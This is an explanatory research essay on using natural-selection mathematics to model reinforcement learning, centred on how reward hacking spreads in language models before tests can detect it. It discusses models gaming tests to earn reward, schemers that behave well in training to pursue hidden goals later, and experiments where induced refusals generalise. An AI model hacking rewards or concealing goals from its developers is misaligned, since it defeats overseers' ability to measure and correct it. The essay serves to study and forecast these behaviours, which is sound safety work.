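Some of the mathematics of natural selection also applies to reinforcement learning. The comparison is useful if we treat the answers a model samples as the population and their reward as fitness. Answers that earn more than the average reward become more common, much as organisms with more offspring do. We can then roughly estimate how long a rewarded behaviour can grow before a test reveals it, though the estimate depends heavily on how training changes the weights.

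### Growth below the detection limit

Suppose a model answers coding problems either honestly or with a hack, and let $p$ be the share of hacks. The replicator equation, a standard model in evolutionary theory, describes how the share of a type changes when some types reproduce faster than others. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, apply it to the actions of a learning system:

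$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p\,(r_{\text{hack}} - \bar{r})$$

Here $r_{\text{hack}}$ is the reward for a hack and $\bar{r}$ the average reward over all answers. With only two behaviours, the average is $p\,r_{\text{hack}} + (1-p)\,r_{\text{honest}}$. Substituting this and writing $s$ for the hack's advantage, $r_{\text{hack}} - r_{\text{honest}}$, gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = s\,p(1-p)$$

Growth is slow at first because there are few hacks to multiply, and slow at the end because few honest answers are left to replace. The log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are easier to track because they rise by the same amount, $s$, at every step.

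Let $s$ be 0.05 per step and let hacks start at one in a million:

| Training step | Share of hacks | Expected hacks in 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.001 |
| 50 | 0.0012% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.015% | 0.15 |
| 160 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 200 | 2.2% | 22 |
| 250 | 21% | 212 |
| 276 | 50% | 500 |

A test with 1,000 samples can reliably detect a behaviour that occurs at a rate of about 0.3% or higher. In this example, the behaviour reaches that rate after 160 steps and 50% after another 116. Its log-odds rise by 13.8 over those 276 steps, and 8.0 of that rise (58%) happens before the test can reliably detect the behaviour. Each tenfold increase in the number of samples would make the behaviour detectable about 46 steps sooner.

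These numbers are illustrative, not measured, and they assume a population large enough to include rare types. A hundred million bacteria include about 100 of a one-in-a-million type, but a training run might sample only 256 answers per step. On the curve in the table, such a run would produce less than one hack on average in its first 100 steps, so there would usually be no hacks for the reward to strengthen.

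### Why an ordinary policy gradient is slower

Reinforcement learning commonly uses a policy gradient, which adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. The simplest case is a softmax policy with two options. Softmax turns scores into probabilities, and with two options only the difference between the scores, $\theta$, matters. This difference equals the log-odds of a hack, so the probability of a hack, $p$, changes with $\theta$ at the rate $p(1-p)$.

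The average reward is $r_{\text{honest}} + sp$, so following its gradient gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = s\,p(1-p) \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\,\frac{d\theta}{dt} = s\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

The extra factor of $p$ makes an enormous difference to rare behaviour. With $s$ still at 0.05:

| Rise in the share of hacks | Replicator equation | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million to 0.3% | 160 steps | 20 million steps |
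| 0.3% to 50% | 116 steps | 6,900 steps |

If the policy has a separate adjustable score for each option, as in Hennes and colleagues' version, the growth rate doubles, so the 20 million steps become 10 million.

A resistant bacterium divides at the same speed however rare its type is, but a model's log-odds for a hack rise only to the extent that the model samples hacks, so a rare hack gets very little reinforcement. The natural gradient corrects for this by dividing the ordinary gradient by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the model's output probabilities. Here the Fisher information is $p(1-p)$, so this gives $d\theta/dt = s$, which is the replicator equation again. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for any number of options.

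The correction is hard to apply to sampled answers. If a behaviour occurs once in a million answers, the one answer that shows it has to count a million times as much. Hennes and colleagues designed an algorithm that imitates the replicator equation. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that this weighting makes the algorithm's updates vary more than those of an ordinary policy gradient. Practical optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient in other ways, and a language model has billions of interacting weights, so a real training run may follow neither curve.

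How to interpret the relearning experiment by Beigi and colleagues depends on whether training is closer to the replicator equation or the plain policy gradient. In that experiment, hacking took 22 steps to return from 3% to 25%, compared with 164 steps in the original run. If the underlying speed of learning was the same both times, the original run must have started at about seven hacks per billion answers under the replicator equation, or at 0.4% under the plain policy gradient. The 0.4% figure is believable, since GPT-OSS-20B produced 0.25% hacks before its training. Under the policy gradient, then, the difference in starting rates would explain the faster relearning without any hidden preparation.

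The policy gradient would also widen differences that the "under 5%" column of the forecast from the combined score doesn't show. If it is fitted to those 22 steps, a checkpoint with 4% hacks would reach 56% in 20 steps, but one with 1% would reach only 1.4%.

### Habits that do not affect the reward

The extra factor of $p$ also favours whichever method is already more common. Suppose a model has two methods of doing a task that earn the same reward and a third that fails, and it starts by using them 10%, 5% and 85% of the time. Under the replicator equation, the two successful methods keep their ratio of 2 to 1, so their shares are 66% and 33% when failures have fallen to 1%. Under the plain policy gradient, the model samples the first method more often and so strengthens it more, and the shares at the same point are about 95% and 4%.

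Barzdukas and colleagues prove that this holds generally in their idealised model, where an option that starts ahead of others earning the same maximum reward keeps extending its lead. Chance can decide which option gets ahead. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the alignment research group Geodesic, describes simulations in which runs that started with two equally common successful actions ended with different mixtures, depending on which action the policy happened to sample early. Genetic drift, the random change in the frequencies of types in a population, can also let one of two equally fit types take over, but unlike the policy gradient, it doesn't favour the more common type on average.

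A developer who looks only for behaviour that raises the reward could miss a trait that spreads during training without affecting the reward, such as a habit of sounding distressed while solving coding problems correctly. Measuring how common such habits are before reinforcement learning begins would give better warning than studying the reward.

### The Price equation

Both growth laws fit into a more general account of change, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970. Let $q_i$ be the share of type $i$ in a population and $z_i$ its trait value, and let primes mark the values one step later. The relative fitness $w_i = q_i'/q_i$ is the factor by which the type's share grows. The change in the average trait is then

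$$\Delta\bar{z} = \sum_i q_i' z_i' - \sum_i q_i z_i = \sum_i (q_i' - q_i)\,z_i + \sum_i q_i'\,\Delta z_i$$

which is the same as

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

The covariance term measures the change due to some types becoming more common. The second term measures the change within the types themselves.

For example, suppose 20% of a model's answers are hacks, with a relative fitness of 1.4, and the rest have a relative fitness of 0.9. Let $z$ be 1 for a hack and 0 for any other answer. Selection raises the share of hacks to $0.2 \times 1.4 = 28\%$, so the covariance term is 0.08. If the model miscopies a tenth of the new hacks as honest answers, the second term is −0.028 and the share ends at 25.2%. The flycatchers' loss of condition when food became scarce also belongs in the second term, and it outweighed the effect of selection.

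Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses this partition to put natural selection and machine learning into one formula:

$$\Delta\theta = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\xi}$$

The force $\mathbf{f}$ is the slope of performance with respect to each parameter or trait. The metric $\mathbf{M}$ converts that slope into a change in the parameters or traits. The bias $\mathbf{b}$ includes effects such as momentum, which keeps some algorithms moving in their previous direction. The term $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ is random noise. In a population, $\mathbf{M}$ is the covariance matrix of the traits, so a trait that doesn't vary cannot respond to selection. In Newton's method, a standard way of finding a maximum or minimum, $\mathbf{M}$ comes from the curvature of the function.

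The formula also accounts for correlated responses, in which selection on one trait changes another. If two traits each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.6, and selection acts only on the first, then

$$\mathbf{M}\mathbf{f} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second trait changes by 60% as much as the first, although it brings no advantage.

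Frank acknowledges that the formula is fundamentally a way of dividing change into parts. It holds whatever happens, so it cannot forecast a trait until someone supplies the metric, the force and the other terms. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls the formula "taxonomic rather than generative" and objects that Frank adds the noise term without deriving it from evolution. Grimmer works out the noise that a faithful simulation of asexual evolution needs. Adding this noise turns stochastic gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, into such a simulation. The Adam optimizer also needs a change to its momentum. This result is more informative than a shared formula, but it applies to modified algorithms, not the ones developers ordinarily run.

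### Is natural selection a form of gradient descent?

A proof circulated among alignment researchers starts from the other side and derives gradient descent from a simple model of selection. A parent produces an exact copy of itself and a mutant, and one of the two survives, with better odds for the fitter one. The proof needs six conditions:

1. The fitness of each genome is fixed.
2. The genome is a list of continuous numbers of constant length.
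3. Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
4. Mutations are vanishingly small.
5. The population never exceeds two.
6. Organisms do not exchange genes.

Under these conditions, a mutation that increases fitness survives more often than its opposite, while mutations perpendicular to the fitness gradient cancel out on average. The average surviving mutation therefore points exactly along the gradient. This also holds without the last two conditions if the population is larger and mixes its genes thoroughly, as long as the fitness function stays fixed and mutations are tiny.

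A critic objected that this doesn't establish an equivalence with stochastic gradient descent. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples, so its noise depends on which examples are drawn. If two weights always move together on individual examples, their noise is perfectly correlated, but in the selection model it would be independent. The step size also follows a different rule. Since only the slope distinguishes one direction from another in the model, almost any method that uses only local information would follow the slope on average.

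The proof's proponent replied that the equivalence held for a broad family of noisy gradient methods, and that the noise distribution was a minor detail. A version of the model where organisms meet a random selection of environments could also produce correlated noise.

The critic is right about the word "equivalence", because the proof establishes only the average direction of movement. The noise around that average matters for forecasting traits, because it can determine which of two equally rewarded habits takes over. The proof also assumes vanishingly small steps, so it doesn't cover the large steps that developers use.

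### One set of weights instead of a population

A bacterial population contains many genomes at once, whereas a training run has one set of weights. The model's sampled answers form a population only briefly, since each one is scored and influences the next weight update but doesn't reproduce. A developer can't isolate a model's tendency to hack the way a biologist can isolate a resistant bacterium and grow it separately.

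Selection can also remove a bacterial type completely, but a behaviour that training suppresses may survive in the weights. For example, Beigi and colleagues' model could still explain exploits after training with correct rewards had reduced its hacking to 3%.

Gradient descent has no recombination, the mixing of genes from different parents. Without recombination, bacteria carrying different useful mutations compete until one lineage acquires both. The lack of recombination is less important in training because each step adds together the changes computed from all the examples in a batch. A single update can therefore improve the model's arithmetic using one example and its grammar using another.

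Because a model's behaviours share the same weights, training one can change others, much as selection on one trait can produce correlated responses in others. Barzdukas and colleagues showed this in Gemma-4-E4B. They labelled the same school-level science questions either A or B and fine-tuned the model to follow two policies. When it reasoned in English, it answered A questions correctly and refused B questions, and when it reasoned in Chinese, it did the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning on B questions only, rewarding correct answers whichever language the model reasoned in. Chinese reasoning rose from 42% to 97% on B questions and from 40% to 95% on A questions, which were not in the training. Accuracy on A questions fell from 55% to 11%, although the model had not lost the ability to answer them.

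The researchers deliberately created the link between language and refusal, so the experiment does not show how often such links arise naturally. It does show that a behaviour can spread to new prompts even if it is never rewarded on them. A biologist can estimate correlated responses from how traits vary together among relatives. To estimate them for a single model, a developer would have to train it or study how its weights affect each behaviour.

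Supervised fine-tuning differs even more from selection, because the developer supplies the answers and can strengthen one the model has never produced. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) shows that when a policy samples an action, the change in that action's score is proportional to $1-p$, so a rare action gets a strong push once it appears. In supervised training, the desired answer appears every time. With a learning rate $\eta$, the two-option model becomes

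$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \eta(1-p) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,p(1-p)^2$$

If $\eta$ is 0.05, an answer with a probability of one in a million reaches 0.3% in 160 steps and 50% in another 136. Its early growth matches the replicator equation almost exactly, even though training does not select among the model's own answers. The closest biological equivalent may be a bacterium that picks up a working gene from another species. Researchers usually produce emergent misalignment with supervised fine-tuning, so the training data is a better guide to it than the original model's behaviour.

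### Different motives that earn the same reward

The behavioural selection model applies the idea of selection to "cognitive patterns", the computations inside an AI that influence its actions. A pattern might be a narrow habit, such as closing every bracket in a program, or a general motive, such as getting a high reward. Training strengthens a pattern when the actions it causes earn more reward.

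The model uses a causal graph, a diagram of which things cause which. For a coding agent, a simplified version is:

> cognitive pattern → actions → tests passed and a good score from the grader → reward → influence on the AI's behaviour in deployment → long-term consequences

Deployment here means the AI's use for real work. To judge a motive's fitness, one asks how much the actions it leads to would increase its influence in deployment. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, by an AI safety organisation, distinguishes three kinds of motive that can all do about as well as possible:

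| Motive | Why it earns a high reward |
|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | It aims at reward itself, or at gaining influence in deployment |
| Schemer | It has a long-term goal and behaves well in training so that it can pursue the goal later |
| Mixture of habits | Each habit, such as passing tests or pleasing the grader, works in the situations where it applies |

A reward-seeker is the best-known kind of fitness-seeker. On an ordinary coding task, it would write a program that passes the tests. Models with other motives, including the one the developer intended, would do the same, so the reward would not distinguish them. If some tests are wrong, a model with the intended motive, which tries to solve the real problem, earns less reward than one that does whatever passes.

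The motives could still lead to different behaviour outside training. Redwood Research discusses "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer an AI control over its own reward in an isolated setting. A reward-seeker should take the offer, even if this makes the developers unwilling to deploy it. A model that wants influence in deployment should refuse, because misbehaving would endanger that influence. But a reward-seeker may also refuse if it doesn't believe the offer.

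Reward can't distinguish between these motives, so predicting which one training produces requires other assumptions, which the model's proponents call implicit priors. Simplicity may favour one general goal over a large collection of habits. Many possible long-term goals would lead to scheming, which might make some form of it more likely. But a schemer has to work out why good behaviour serves its goal, and training may remove this extra reasoning if the AI never needs it. Habits from pretraining may also survive because reinforcement learning never samples anything better. Nobody has measured how much weight each of these considerations deserves.

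Developers add another round of selection when they test a model and retrain it if they dislike the result. They can also choose between rival models at this stage, which makes the process more like selection in a population. Proponents of outside assessment worry that such retraining could select for motives that tests don't reveal, such as a desire for influence. Redwood Research shares this worry, but its argument relies on idealised motives rather than experiments.

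Geodesic's simulations illustrate why the starting point matters. Geodesic gave a toy model three ways of thinking: one ineffective, one aligned and one misaligned. The aligned and misaligned patterns succeeded equally often during training but behaved differently elsewhere. Runs that started with different shares of these two patterns had identical success rates throughout training, yet generalised differently. Behavioural tests in new situations, or internal measurements that track the motive, could reveal differences between such runs that do not appear in a reward curve.

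### Toy scaling laws for reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 forum post, asks when training would favour reasoning about the reward over skills specific to each task. In each training environment, the model either reasons about how to get reward, with probability $p$, or does not. If the average reward is $a$ with such reasoning and $b$ without it, the overall average is

$$R = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

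The difference $a - b$ is the "skill gap", which plays the same role as $s$ in the replicator equation. Unlike $s$, it changes during training, because the model gets better at whichever approach it uses. Reward-seeking usually starts very rare, so the model mostly practises task-specific skills, which may close the gap before reward-seeking becomes common.

More varied training can reverse this outcome. Asking what the grader will check may help a model in many environments, while knowing the format of one task does not. Suppose that training in one environment strengthens reward-seeking in every other environment by 10% as much as in its own. With 101 similar environments, reward-seeking then develops $1 + 100 \times 0.1 = 11$ times as fast as with one, while task-specific skills develop no faster if they don't transfer.

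In the simulations, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments are needed before it takes over. The boundary for takeover is nearly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, so the number of environments needed is roughly a power of the initial rarity. This pattern may depend on the growth law. If the log-odds of reward-seeking rose at a rate unaffected by rarity, the number needed would grow only with the logarithm of the rarity, and the line would curve.

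The post offers hypotheses, not evidence about real models. It assumes that task skills and reasoning about reward don't help each other, although someone who knows what the grader wants still has to write the program. It also sorts all reasoning into two types. One commenter suggested adding a penalty for learning each skill, since a general approach might win just because it avoids learning many special ones.

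The post proposes an experiment to test the theory. Researchers would fine-tune a language model so that reward-seeking reasoning is common enough to sample and gives a known advantage, then train the model on one environment at a time. If reward-seeking reasoning grew along the predicted curve, they could train the model on different numbers of environments and check whether greater variety made it more likely to take over.

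### What selection can predict

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, in an idealised policy gradient with fixed options and unlimited training, selection eliminates every option that earns less than the highest reward. But the course of training can be a misleading guide to which option eventually wins. Geodesic considers a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly but could hack all of them, so honest attempts earn an average of 0.8 and hacks earn 1.

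Suppose such a model starts with 90% failures, 9% honest attempts and 1% hacks. The average reward is 0.082. The push on each option's score is its share multiplied by its advantage over this average, which gives 0.065 for honest attempts and 0.009 for hacks. Training therefore strengthens honest attempts about seven times as much as hacks, even though hacks earn more. Once the model has stopped failing and 99% of its attempts are honest, the average reward is 0.802. Honest attempts now earn slightly less than average, so training begins to weaken them in favour of hacks. A developer who stopped training before this shift had gone far could still get a mostly honest model.

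The rewards also do not determine how the rewarded behaviour generalises to other situations. In another experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, a model learned to answer questions labelled with years up to a cutoff and refuse later ones. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025, then on those labelled 2026, moved the cutoff forward each time, but the model still refused every question labelled 2027.

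Selection reasoning is therefore most useful for favoured and rare traits. An analysis of the rewards can identify a favoured trait, and a growth equation can describe how a rare one spreads. Neither method shows whether the selected model also has a conditional trait that training never triggers. The growth equation also has no term for preparation, so it predicts the same future for two models with the same $p$ and $s$, even if only one is prepared. To account for preparation, a researcher would have to measure something else, such as how quickly the model learns the behaviour from a known starting rate.

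Even for a rare trait, an accurate forecast depends on using the right growth law. Suppose a developer measures 0.5% hacks at step 300 and 1% at step 350, with enough samples to trust both figures. Hacks will reach 50% about 330 steps later if their log-odds are rising steadily, but only about 53 steps later if they follow the plain policy gradient. A third measurement at step 400 would distinguish the two cases, because the hack rate would be 2% in the first and 19% in the second. In the second case, however, the developer would have only about three steps left before half the answers were hacks.
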